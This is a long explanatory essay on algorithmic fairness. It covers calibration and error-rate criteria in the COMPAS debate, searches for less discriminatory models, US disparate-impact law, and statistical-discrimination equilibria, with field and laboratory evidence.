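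Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, defends calibration with an example about coins. Everyone in two rooms holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reports that chance as its score and predicts heads whenever it exceeds one half. Suppose room A has 12 people with coins marked 75 percent and 8 with coins marked 12.5 percent, while room B has 10 with coins marked 60 percent and 10 with coins marked 40 percent. Each room can expect ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. The expected results still differ:

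| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

No one could predict the tosses better, and the predictor ignores which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that the predictor is plainly fair, so neither equal error rates nor equal PPV can be necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only one of these criteria that the example does not rule out. The argument therefore counts against Northpointe's measure (equal PPV) as well as ProPublica's (equal error rates), since a calibrated score can have unequal PPV once a cutoff turns it into a flag.

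The philosophers and computer scientists who replied to Hedden deny that the conclusion applies to people. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. They argue that the mark on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score is based on what other people with similar records did. This is a real difference, because no further evidence could improve the forecast for a coin marked 60 percent, but a model with better inputs might give a defendant with a score of 60 percent a score of 20 or 90 percent instead.

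The difference matters in Patty and Penn's hiring example, where the employer rejected every qualified woman because of a test it might have replaced. The reply shows that unequal error rates in a model of people may point to a fixable fault, but not that the rates must be equal. Hedden already allows that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness without being unfair in themselves.

### The case for equal error rates

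A judge would want to know the PPV, the probability that a flagged person will reoffend. A defendant who is not going to reoffend is concerned with the chance of being flagged anyway. If that chance is higher in one group, the members who would not reoffend are worse off through no fault of their own. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro based their 2016 paper *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* on equal error rates. They did not require calibration, so they avoided the conflict and could look for the most accurate yes-or-no predictions with equal error rates.

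Chouldechova calculates how differences in error rates can affect punishment. If a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, Black and white defendants who do not reoffend will have average sentences that differ by that amount times the difference in false positive rates. If a COMPAS flag added one year, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve 78 days more on average than white defendants who did not. Among defendants without a new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. The remaining difference must come from COMPAS's other inputs, such as its questions about employment, housing and crime among friends and family.

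The false positive rate is relevant even though nobody knows at the time of the decision who will reoffend. This is a difficulty for the criterion, because the judge has to treat people according to the evidence, and two defendants with equal risk on that evidence may go on to behave differently. But people routinely judge a medical test by how often it gives healthy patients a false alarm, although the doctor doesn't know beforehand who is healthy. The rate describes who bears the system's mistakes, and a legislature deciding whether to use the system can reasonably care about that.

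Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute measured different kinds of things. Equal PPV bears on what a judge should believe about a flagged person, but fairness usually concerns what the judge does, so Hellman considers PPV a poor measure of fairness. The distinction is useful, but calibration still matters because what a judge should do depends partly on what the judge should believe. For example, a judge who imposes the same sentence after every flag treats people at 75 and 50 percent risk alike.

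Hellman's preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. This ratio can differ between groups even when the predictor uses the same cutoff for both. In the coin example, it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. The COMPAS ratios, 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, therefore do not by themselves show that the tool is cautious about Black defendants and lenient towards white defendants. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice, but does not claim that it is itself unfair.

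Hellman's proposed remedy is to make predictions more accurate, even if this means using race to decide how much weight to give other inputs. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and a model that ignores race cannot account for this. Hellman argues that US constitutional law does not rule out every use of racial categories, although designers often assume that the law forbids using race in this way.

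Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, goes further and argues that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. The example where the rates were 40 percent in group A and 13.3 percent in group B shows why they are not sufficient. A designer could equalise the rates by flagging 200 more harmless people in B at random, which would make nobody in A better off.

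These arguments leave less disagreement than the COMPAS dispute suggests. Hedden and Hellman both treat a gap in error rates as a possible sign of unfairness, and on either view someone should find its cause before changing the model. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that miscalibration is also unfair in some settings and not in others, so an example from one setting cannot settle the question for the rest. For instance, a hospital that gives extra nursing care to patients with high scores should compare false negative rates first, because the people harmed are the sick patients the model misses.

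## Looking for another model or another decision rule

A designer who still faces a decision gap can change what the employer does with the predictions or change the model that produces them. The designer can easily calculate what the employer would lose under a different decision rule. The loss from using a different model is harder to determine, because someone has to search for that model and measurement noise can make a poor search look successful.

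### Keeping the predictions and moving the cutoff

In the running example with the noisier test, accurate predictions average 100 in group A and 90 in group B, with an SD of 7.07 in each. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group and the employer hires everyone with a prediction of at least 100. It hires 500 people from A and 79 from B, and the ability of all those hired averages 105.3.

With a cutoff of 103.9 for A and 93.9 for B, the employer hires the same number of people as before, but now 28.9 percent of each group. Their average ability is 103.4. The predictions don't change, so the average gap and the same-evidence gap remain, but the decision gap disappears.

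| Rule | Hired from A | Hired from B | Decision gap | Average ability of hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at a prediction of 100 | 50.0% | 7.9% | 42.1 points | 105.3 |
| One cutoff at a test score of 103.4 | 40.6% | 17.2% | 23.4 points | 104.9 |
| Cutoffs at predictions of 103.9 and 93.9 | 28.9% | 28.9% | 0 | 103.4 |

Hiring at random would give an average of 95, so the employer keeps 8.4 of the 10.3 points it gained by using predictions. In effect, 211 people from B replace 211 people from A. The first swaps lose almost no points, because both people have predictions near 100, but the last lose 10 points each. Hires from A now average 108.4 and hires from B 98.4, a wider difference than the single cutoff produced.

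Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses predictions but not which predictor it uses. An employer may have reason to change how many places each group gets for the sake of fairness. Whatever the number, the employer does best to give a group's places to its applicants with the highest expected ability, and the most accurate predictor identifies those applicants.

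The middle row of the table shows what happens if the designer hides group membership instead. A single cutoff on the test score hires the same people as separate cutoffs on the accurate predictions, 101.7 for A and 96.7 for B. Hiding group membership therefore also adjusts between groups, but by an amount that nobody chose. Here it doesn't change the ranking within either group, because a higher score always means a higher prediction for members of the same group. When several inputs mean different things in different groups, a blind predictor also ranks people incorrectly within their own group. In an example from college admissions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

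Their argument takes the label as given. If the label is slanted against one group, as health costs were, fairness is a good reason to change the predictor too. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker already has the best predictor.

### Many models with the same accuracy

In practice nobody has the best predictor. Developers train on a limited sample, and the model they get depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as which records go into the training set and which random numbers are used to start training. Many models therefore predict about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) call this model multiplicity in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

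Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for loans, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women would repay. One model wrongly approves ten men and wrongly rejects ten women, so it approves 40 men and 10 women. Another wrongly approves three men and seven women and wrongly rejects eight men and two women, so it approves 25 of each. Both models are right about 80 people, and both make ten wrong approvals and ten wrong rejections, so a lender that cares only about repayment has no reason to prefer either.

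In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculate the maximum accuracy of decisions that select both groups at the same rate. A perfect model would approve 30 men and 20 women in this example. Equalising the rates means changing at least ten of the 100 decisions, so accuracy can be at most 90 percent. For the COMPAS defendants, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 95 percent. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put the tool's actual accuracy at around 65 percent, roughly the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice.

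So the arithmetic of base rates will rarely justify a decision gap. But the calculation assumes that someone can see the outcomes in advance and choose whom to misjudge. A real model can use only its inputs, and Laufer and colleagues warn that a reasonable model cannot reach every combination that the arithmetic allows. The employer in the running example already makes the best predictions it can from its one test, so any other rule that hires 579 people will lower the average ability of those hired.

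The strongest claim in the literature comes from Black and colleagues, who write that whenever a model has a disparate impact, an equally good model with less of it almost always exists. Their companion article, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), limits the claim to cases where the original model falls short of the best achievable accuracy. Even then, multiplicity guarantees only a model that predicts differently, and the difference could favour either group. Experiments are needed to show how often a useful alternative turns up.

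### How to run a search

A sound search goes roughly like this:

1. Before training anything, the developer fixes the label, the measure of accuracy, the measure of the gap and the loss of accuracy it will accept.
2. It splits the records at random into three parts, one for training, one for choosing and one for the final test.
3. It trains many models on the training records, varying the random seed, the sample of records, the inputs or the settings. The models don't need group membership as an input.
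4. It measures every model on the choosing records, discards those that are not accurate enough, and picks the one with the smallest gap.
5. It measures the chosen model and the original on the test records, which it has not used until now, and reports both accuracy and the gap.

If the developer skips the last step, the chosen model's gap may look small only by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the gaps measured on the choosing records have a random error with an SD of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps will be about 5 points on average. The developer would seem to have halved the gap, but it would still be about 10 points when measured on the test records. When real models are measured on the same people, the errors in their measured gaps are correlated, so the apparent reduction is usually smaller.

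Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example with two sets of loan records, one for measuring accuracy and another for measuring the gap between groups. A rule that approves only those who repaid in the first set and everyone in the second has perfect accuracy and no gap, but is useless for new applicants. They conclude that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm can work. A court also has to ask whether the proposed model could reasonably be expected to perform as well on new people.

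The developer also has to decide when to stop searching. If each model is an independent draw, the chance that the next one beats all the previous ones is 1 in 61 after 60 models. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a stopping rule. The developer multiplies an upper bound on the chance of an improvement by an upper bound on its expected size, and stops when the product is no longer worth the cost of training another model. A company could show a court the calculation as evidence that it had searched enough.

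Hays and colleagues tested the rule on public data about credit, employment and mortgages, drawing samples of 3,000 people and training 5,000 models on each. The gap in selection rates often varied by about 20 percent between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost a tiny fraction of a cent per model. They expect less variation, and so smaller gains, in the much larger datasets that lenders use.

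### What searches have found

Laufer and colleagues retrained models 100 times and picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. On census data, where the models predicted who earned more than $50,000, the chosen model's gap on new records was smaller than the average model's by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, 1.7 for logistic regression and 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests. The chosen random forests were also slightly better at the task than average, but the chosen logistic regression was worse.

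On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, where the gap was already small, Laufer and colleagues found no reliable reduction. The model they picked had the smallest gap on new records in about 1 percent of trials, the same rate as picking one of the 100 models at random. Even on the census data, the model they picked had the smallest gap in only 30 to 73 percent of trials. A developer who searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and they advise against punishing firms for this.

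Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, search more systematically. Their program searches all linear models for the one with the smallest difference between groups in false negative rates, here the share of creditworthy applicants refused. The chosen model may not raise either overall error rate by more than a set amount. If the program runs to completion, as it did in 14 of 18 audits, it also proves that no linear model could do better on those records. This proof would help a lender accused of not looking hard enough, but it does not cover other kinds of model or other inputs.

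One audit compared applicants who had little credit history with everyone else. The difference in false negative rates fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points on the records used for the search, and from 10.2 to 2.3 points on new records. The difference narrowed on new records in 15 of the 18 audits.

In all 12 audits that used the two credit datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of the future defaulters in the new records than the original model did. In the audit just described, that share rose from 11.6 to 12.6 percent, and the share of creditworthy applicants refused rose from 51.2 to 52.1 percent. On the German data, which left only about 200 people for the final test, the share of defaulters approved rose by 15 to 41 points. The searches usually found a narrower gap, but they did not show that the gap could be narrowed without increasing such errors.

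Black and colleagues report two further cases. Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova searched for alternatives to a criminal risk model, and found some whose accuracy was within 1 percent of the original and whose racial disparity in selection rates was more than 10 percent lower. The other case involved Upstart, a US lender that uses machine learning and data on borrowers' education. It agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, under an arrangement with two advocacy groups. (Two of the article's authors advised one of those groups.)

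The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate than white applicants. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), the monitor found no close proxies for protected groups and no disparities in pricing. It then tried different combinations of inputs and settings and found several models with smaller approval gaps. It treated a model as equivalent to the original if its performance fell within the range of uncertainty for the original's performance.

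Upstart declined to adopt the recommended approach, saying that it would reduce accuracy too much. The monitor's standard is open to question, because a model can be slightly but consistently worse and still fall inside that range. Comparing the two models loan by loan would measure the difference in accuracy more precisely. The search had taken almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model that the monitor was trying to improve.

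### When a model lies inside the frontier

*Algorithm Design* (2021), by Annie Liang, Jay Lu and Xiaosheng Mu, gives a general account of when fairness and accuracy conflict. It describes each algorithm by its error rates in two groups and measures unfairness by the gap between them. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm with the same inputs can lower one of these three numbers without raising another.

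The shape of the frontier depends on the inputs. Suppose the best algorithm for men has an error rate of 10 percent for men and 20 percent for women, and the best one for women has an error rate of 18 percent for men and 12 percent for women. Each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best algorithm, so the inputs are "group-balanced". Error rates are equal somewhere between the two algorithms. Moving from either algorithm towards equal error rates makes predictions worse for one group and better for the other.

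Now suppose the best algorithm for men has error rates of 10 percent for men and 25 percent for women, and the best for women has rates of 14 and 20 percent. Men do better even under the algorithm that is best for women, so the inputs are skewed towards men. No algorithm can bring the women's rate below 20 percent, so the designer can reduce the gap further only by making predictions worse for men, and perhaps for women too, for example by accepting 22 percent for both. Liang, Lu and Mu prove that the frontier can include choices that harm both groups to make their error rates more equal when inputs are skewed, but never when inputs are group-balanced. A designer with skewed inputs should look for better evidence about the group that the model predicts less accurately.

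An algorithm that takes group membership as an input can reach the lowest error rate for both groups at once. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) restates the result that removing group membership makes the available choices strictly worse exactly when the remaining inputs are strictly group-balanced.

The three rules in the hiring table are also on a frontier, in this case between average ability and the decision gap. An employer that hired the same number of people with a gap of 42 points and an average ability of 104 would be inside that frontier, so it could not say that accuracy required its gap. A successful search shows that the original model was inside the frontier, but the new model may be inside it too, and the rest of the gap may not be necessary either.

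### What US law requires

US disparate-impact law depends on a similar comparison. Under this doctrine, which dates to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. Black and colleagues describe three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact on a disadvantaged group. The defendant then shows business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, such as predicting default. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

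The law is vague about how good the alternative has to be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds that courts and regulators use phrases ranging from "equally effective" to "approximately equally effective". In practice, some lenders accept a model that is within one or two percentage points of the original, within its margin of error, or better than an earlier version. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few people who work in fair lending described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within a tolerance of 1 to 2 percent. Others searched far less, and several complained that regulators had never said how to test. The choice of tolerance has a large effect because the first reductions in a gap require only a small loss in performance. In the hiring table, closing almost half the gap lowers ability by 0.4 points, and closing the rest lowers it by another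 1.5.

According to Gillis and colleagues, lending and housing cases rarely reach the third step. An outsider seldom has the data to build an alternative model. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies to search for alternatives before they use a model, and note that no court had yet ruled on such a duty.

Federal policy has since moved away from disparate-impact liability. In an executive order signed on 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close most pending charges based on disparate impact alone. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact claims, and in December the Justice Department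 removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule a court. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into Title VII, the employment law, in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. As recently as May 2026, Hays and colleagues wrote that US law can penalise firms that fail to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The doctrine is weakest in credit, where it rests on agency rules and lower-court decisions.

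A company that stops looking for alternatives because federal agencies have lost interest still runs a legal risk, since private plaintiffs and states have continued to bring cases. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let older job applicants jointly pursue a disparate-impact claim over screening software sold by Workday. In July Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender, Earnest, partly over the effects of its underwriting model on Black and Hispanic applicants. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December.

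The ban on disparate treatment, which the Supreme Court applied in the *Manhart* pension case, is a separate obstacle to cutoffs that differ by group. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders may not base decisions on race either. In 2023, the Court ruled against race-conscious selection in college admissions, the setting that Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues used.

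Choosing between models by the size of their group gaps carries less legal risk, but still some. Black and colleagues argue that a developer who uses group data only to test models, not to train them, should not be liable for disparate treatment. The main difficulty is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few minority candidates had passed. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, since it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. This gives developers a good reason to compare models before anyone has applied, when no candidate has a passing result to lose.

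If the groups in the running example differ by race or sex, Title VII prohibits both the separate cutoffs and the accurate predictions, because those predictions adjust each score by group. That leaves the employer with one cutoff on the test score, which produces a decision gap of 23.4 points. A plaintiff could challenge that gap by pointing to a better test.

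## When people respond to the predictions

The discouragement Arrow described can lead to what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium, in which beliefs about a group cause behaviour that makes those beliefs true. This is one way an accurate model could keep a disparity going.

### Two accurate beliefs about identical groups

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, turned Arrow's idea into a model of who gets the better jobs. Each worker first learns what training would cost and decides whether to train. Only workers who train are qualified for the better job. An employer then sees the worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, and decides whether to give the worker that job.

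The employer sets the lowest result it will accept based on how many members of the group it believes have trained. If it thinks most have, it infers that a mediocre result probably comes from a qualified worker who was unlucky, so it sets a low standard. Workers know roughly what standard they will face, and they train if that improves their chances enough to justify the cost. The system is in equilibrium when the share who train equals the share the employer expected.

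In one version of the model, workers take a test that they can pass, fail or get an "unclear" result on. Suppose qualified workers get "unclear" 60 percent of the time and otherwise pass, while unqualified workers get "unclear" 20 percent of the time and otherwise fail. The better job is worth 1 to a worker. Training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if training is worth 0.6, 60 percent of workers train. An employer gains 1 from putting a qualified worker in the better job and loses 3 from putting an unqualified one there, so it gives a worker that job only if the worker has at least a 75 percent chance of being qualified.

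If employers accept unclear results, a trained worker is sure to get the job, and an untrained worker has a 20 percent chance. Training is therefore worth 0.8, so 80 percent of workers train. Of every 100 workers, 48 trained and 4 untrained ones have unclear results. Employers are right to accept workers with unclear results, because 48 of those 52, or 92 percent, are qualified.

If employers reject unclear results, a trained worker gets the job only by passing, which happens 40 percent of the time, and an untrained worker never gets it. Training is therefore worth 0.4, so 40 percent of workers train. Out of 100 workers, 24 trained and 12 untrained workers have unclear results. The chance that a worker with an unclear result is trained is 24/36, or 67 percent, which is low enough that employers are right to reject them.

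| Per 100 workers | Unclear results accepted | Unclear results rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 40 |
| Chance that a worker with an unclear result is qualified | 92% | 67% |
| Get the better job | 84 | 16 |
| Employers' net gain | 68 | 16 |

Suppose groups A and B have the same training costs and take the same test, but employers accept unclear results from group A and reject them from group B. The average gap is then 40 percentage points, the same-evidence gap for workers with unclear results is 25 points, and the decision gap is 68 points.

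These employers' belief about group B is accurate, and they would find it confirmed even if they learned whether every worker they rejected was qualified. The same information would correct a false belief that had survived only because nobody tested it. A model fitted to these records would predict that a worker from B with an unclear result has a 67 percent chance of being qualified, and it would be calibrated on new workers too. Thousands of other models could be tried, but they would all be compared on the same records. None of these checks could reveal that the accurate prediction would be 92 percent if employers accepted workers from B with unclear results.

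An accurate model can therefore sustain a disparity that accuracy doesn't require. Predictions that treated the two groups alike would be just as accurate once workers had responded to them.

The state a group ends up in depends on employers' initial beliefs. In the example, employers profit from accepting unclear results if at least 50 percent of the group has trained. If they believe the share is above that, 80 percent of the next cohort trains, and if they believe it is below, 40 percent does. Fang and Moro note that most theories of this kind explain why inequality persists but not how it began, which they attribute to history. For instance, group B might have faced higher training costs a generation ago, or employers who disliked it.

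The lower state is worse for both employers and workers, but no employer can end it alone. An employer that accepted unclear results from B would gain 24 and lose 36 for every 100 workers. Its policy would not persuade more people to train, because workers in the model don't know in advance which employer they will meet.

### Other ways for groups to drift apart

Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz published a model in 1983 in which identical groups diverge because employers have a noisier test for one of them. As Fang and Moro set it out, a worker's ability is a + bX, where a is natural ability and X is the amount of training, which costs cX²/2. Employers pay each worker their predicted ability. One more point of ability therefore raises expected pay by only r points, where r is the reliability of the test. Workers train until the cost of a little more training, cX, equals the return, br,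 which gives

X = br/c

and training adds b²r/c to ability. Suppose b²/c is 10 points. If r is 0.8 for group A and 0.5 for group B, training adds 8 points in A and 5 in B, so the groups end up 3 points apart. When ability was fixed, unequal tests produced no average gap at all. An equally good test for B would close this gap, whereas in Coate and Loury's model the groups already take the same test and the expectations have to change.

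In both models, group A loses nothing if B catches up. In Andrea Moro and Peter Norman's *A General Equilibrium Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2004), the groups affect each other through wages. Production requires both skilled and unskilled workers, and skilled workers earn less when there are more of them. One group can then specialise in skilled work and the other in unskilled work, even when equal treatment would have only one possible outcome. Members of the skilled group may lose if the other group trains more, which gives them a reason to oppose a remedy.

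Machine-learning researchers reached a similar idea by studying how to refit a model as its data change. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, covers any prediction whose use changes the outcomes. A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data that its own use generates. In the hiring example, the predictions of 92 and 67 percent are both stable, so a company that refitted its model every year would see no reason to change either.

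Perdomo and colleagues also give a condition under which there is only one stable model. Suppose that changing the model's parameters by some amount shifts the data by at most ε times that amount. If ε is small enough relative to the curvature of the loss, repeated refitting leads to the same stable model from any starting point. The hiring example breaks this condition, because the share who train jumps from 40 to 80 percent as employers' belief crosses 50 percent. Someone who suspects that a group is in the worse of two stable states therefore has to show that people respond strongly enough to break it.

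A performatively optimal model has the lowest error on the data that result from its use. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.037 when employers accept unclear results and 0.080 when they reject them, so outcomes are easier to predict in the state where more people train. But low error is a poor guide to which state is better. If employers hired nobody, nobody would train, and predicting zero for everyone would be perfectly accurate.

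Lydia Liu, Ashia Wilson and others studied a model closer to Coate and Loury's in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making When Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). People decide whether to become qualified, and an institution keeps updating its decision rule in its own interest. If some rule can perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people within each group, using a separate rule for each group gives the best outcome. If no rule can, as with the three-result test, separate rules may help or harm a group depending on where it starts. In either case, subsidising the cost of becoming qualified creates better equilibria for the disadvantaged group.

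### When preferential hiring helps and when it backfires

The simplest way out of the worse state is for employers to ignore group membership. Suppose B makes up 10 percent of workers. Then 76 percent of all workers have trained, and a worker with an unclear result has about a 90 percent chance of being qualified, so employers accept everyone with that result. At first this prediction is much too high for B, where the true figure is 67 percent. But the next cohort of B faces the same standard as A and trains at the same rate, after which group membership no longer helps predict who is qualified. A comparison made at the start would have shown that ignoring group membership reduced accuracy, but not that the loss was temporary.

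This works in the example as long as B is no more than three-quarters of the workforce. If B's share is larger, blind employers reject unclear results from everyone and A falls to 40 percent as well.

Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator can rarely see all the evidence behind a hiring decision. That objection is weaker when a model makes the decision and the company keeps the model's inputs, although proxies for group membership could still defeat the remedy. Coate and Loury instead study a policy that requires employers to give the better job to equal shares of both groups, which a regulator can check from results alone.

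In the example, employers must then hire 84 percent of B. This costs them less than turning away members of A if B is under about 19 percent of workers. Hiring everyone with a pass or an unclear result gets them only to 52 percent, so they must also hire two-thirds of those who fail. An untrained worker from B now misses the job only by being in the rejected third of those who fail, which happens 27 percent of the time. Training is worth 0.27 instead of 0.4, so fewer people train, and employers must hire even more of those who fail. The share who train falls from 40 to 27 percent, then to 22, and settles at 20.

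Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The decision gap is zero, but the average gap has grown from 40 to 60 points, and employers' low opinion of B is accurate. If the government withdrew the quota, employers would go back to rejecting B applicants with unclear results.

Under the quota, 80 percent of both groups could also train, but that outcome is unstable. If employers believed that 79 percent of B had trained, they would hire a few who failed, and the share of B who train would drop to 76 percent, then 67, 49 and 31.

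A different labour market gives the opposite result. Suppose the job is worth only 0.5 to workers and employers need only a 50 percent chance that a worker is qualified. Without a quota, 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B train, and employers' beliefs about both groups are again correct. The quota now requires employers to hire 52 percent of each group. If B is a small minority, employers meet the quota by hiring its members with unclear results and a quarter of those who fail. The value of training to members of B rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because hiring those with unclear results raises the incentive to train more than hiring some who fail lowers it. The share of B that trains rises to 30 percent, then 34 and 37, and approaches 40. By then employers treat the groups alike without being required to, and the government can drop the quota.

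According to a rough rule from Coate and Loury, a quota is certain to remove the stereotype if the test is a weak indicator of who has trained, or if the average worker would find training a poor investment even under the most favourable standard. Otherwise, the quota may or may not work.

The effect of a hiring target depends on its level as well as on the market. In the first example, full equality did harm because employers had to hire people who failed. They could have met a target of 52 percent by accepting people with unclear results and still rejecting those who failed. Training would then have been worth 0.8, and the next cohort of B would have trained and been hired at the same rates as A, without further pressure.

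Paying workers avoids the problem, because a bonus for getting the job makes training more attractive whatever standard employers set. With a bonus of slightly more than 0.25 for getting the better job, just over half of B would train even while employers rejected unclear results. Employers would then start accepting unclear results, and the government could phase out the bonus. A large subsidy to employers can backfire as a quota does, because it encourages them to hire people who fail. Coate and Loury prefer paying workers except when employers never give anyone from the group the better job. In that case, no bonus for getting the job will persuade people to train, and a hiring mandate may be the only way to start.

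Preferences can also widen a skill gap that stereotypes did not cause. Coate and Loury show that if B has higher training costs, perhaps because of worse schools, and standards are already low, even a mild preference reduces the share of B who train while raising the share who get the job.

### Evidence from supermarkets

The best field evidence concerns effort at work, not training. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer set the cashiers' shifts, so they worked under different managers on different days and could not choose which manager they worked under. About 28 percent had North African or sub-Saharan African names. The researchers used names to identify minority workers because French law prevents employers from asking about ethnicity.

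The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how much faster a person sorts words when North African names share a side of the screen with words for bad workers than when French names do. The researchers then compared how each cashier performed under more and less biased managers. They also compared this difference between minority and majority cashiers, in case biased managers were worse at managing everyone.

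When a minority cashier worked with a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher, the results relative to majority cashiers were:

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Change for minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being absent | 1.6% | +1.0 percentage point |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | about 0 | −3.3 |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | −0.28 |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | +1.2 |

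Glover and colleagues conclude that biased managers interacted less with minority cashiers, who then put in less effort. In a later survey, minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember biased managers. They did not say that these managers disliked them, and they reported being given less of the cleaning, the least pleasant task, so dislike doesn't seem to explain the lower effort.

Across all days, minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well, so a model fitted to the chain's records would have shown almost no average gap and no sign of a problem. On days with unbiased managers, however, minority cashiers served 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers. Glover and colleagues suggest that the chain had been hiring minority applicants to a higher standard because bias lowered their performance. In line with this, 16 percent of minority cashiers had education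 beyond high school, compared with 5 percent of majority cashiers.

The 9 percent figure is less certain than the evidence that bias lowers performance. Few managers were unbiased, so the figure comes from only 301 cashier-days, and the managers took the test about 17 months after the period studied. The design also cannot show whether low expectations discourage people from acquiring skills. A cashier who had learned less because of biased managers would bring the same skills to work every day, whoever was in charge.

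### Evidence from the laboratory

Experimenters can give participants the training decision directly. *Experimenting with affirmative action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model and reproduced most features of the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but did not reproduce the patronizing outcome. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007), attributed this to a "certainty effect" that made participants train more than the theory predicts. People tend to give extra weight to a certain outcome, and under this kind of quota a trained worker is certain to get the job.

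Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd (2013), in *Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota*, added the case in which the quota should make things worse, using the same 80 and 40 percent as the example above. Ninety students in Melbourne played workers from the disadvantaged group, while a computer played the employers and the other workers. The percentages who trained before, during and after the quota were:

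| Predicted effect of the quota | Predicted shares | Observed shares |
|---|---|---|
| Training rises to equality | 10, 40, 40 | 45, 51, 48 |
| Training rises part of the way | 10, 20, 10 | 41, 36, 31 |
| Training falls | 40, 20, 40 | 59, 46, 48 |

The fall from 59 to 46 percent in the last row may partly reflect a general trend, since participants in all three settings tended to train less as the session went on. After allowing for this trend and for training costs, Feltovich and colleagues found no significant effect of introducing the quota in that setting, although their estimates were too imprecise to rule out the predicted fall of 20 points for most of the session. They did find that training rose when the quota ended. The experiment gives the theory of discouragement some support, but less than the raw percentages suggest, and it doesn't test how real employers form beliefs.

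In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2021), participants played workers and employers. The experimenters labelled workers green or purple and at first made training more expensive for purple workers. They then made the costs equal, but showed everyone a running record of how often workers of each colour had trained and been hired. Purple workers continued to train less, and employers continued to hire fewer of them.

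A subsidy for hiring purple workers almost eliminated the difference in hiring, and purple workers trained more. The difference returned when the subsidy ended, even if the subsidy had been large enough to make hiring a purple worker the best choice whatever the employer believed. Only a policy kept in place twice as long had some lasting effect. Dianat and colleagues asked employers for their beliefs throughout and found that the subsidy had led employers to hire more purple workers but had hardly changed those beliefs.

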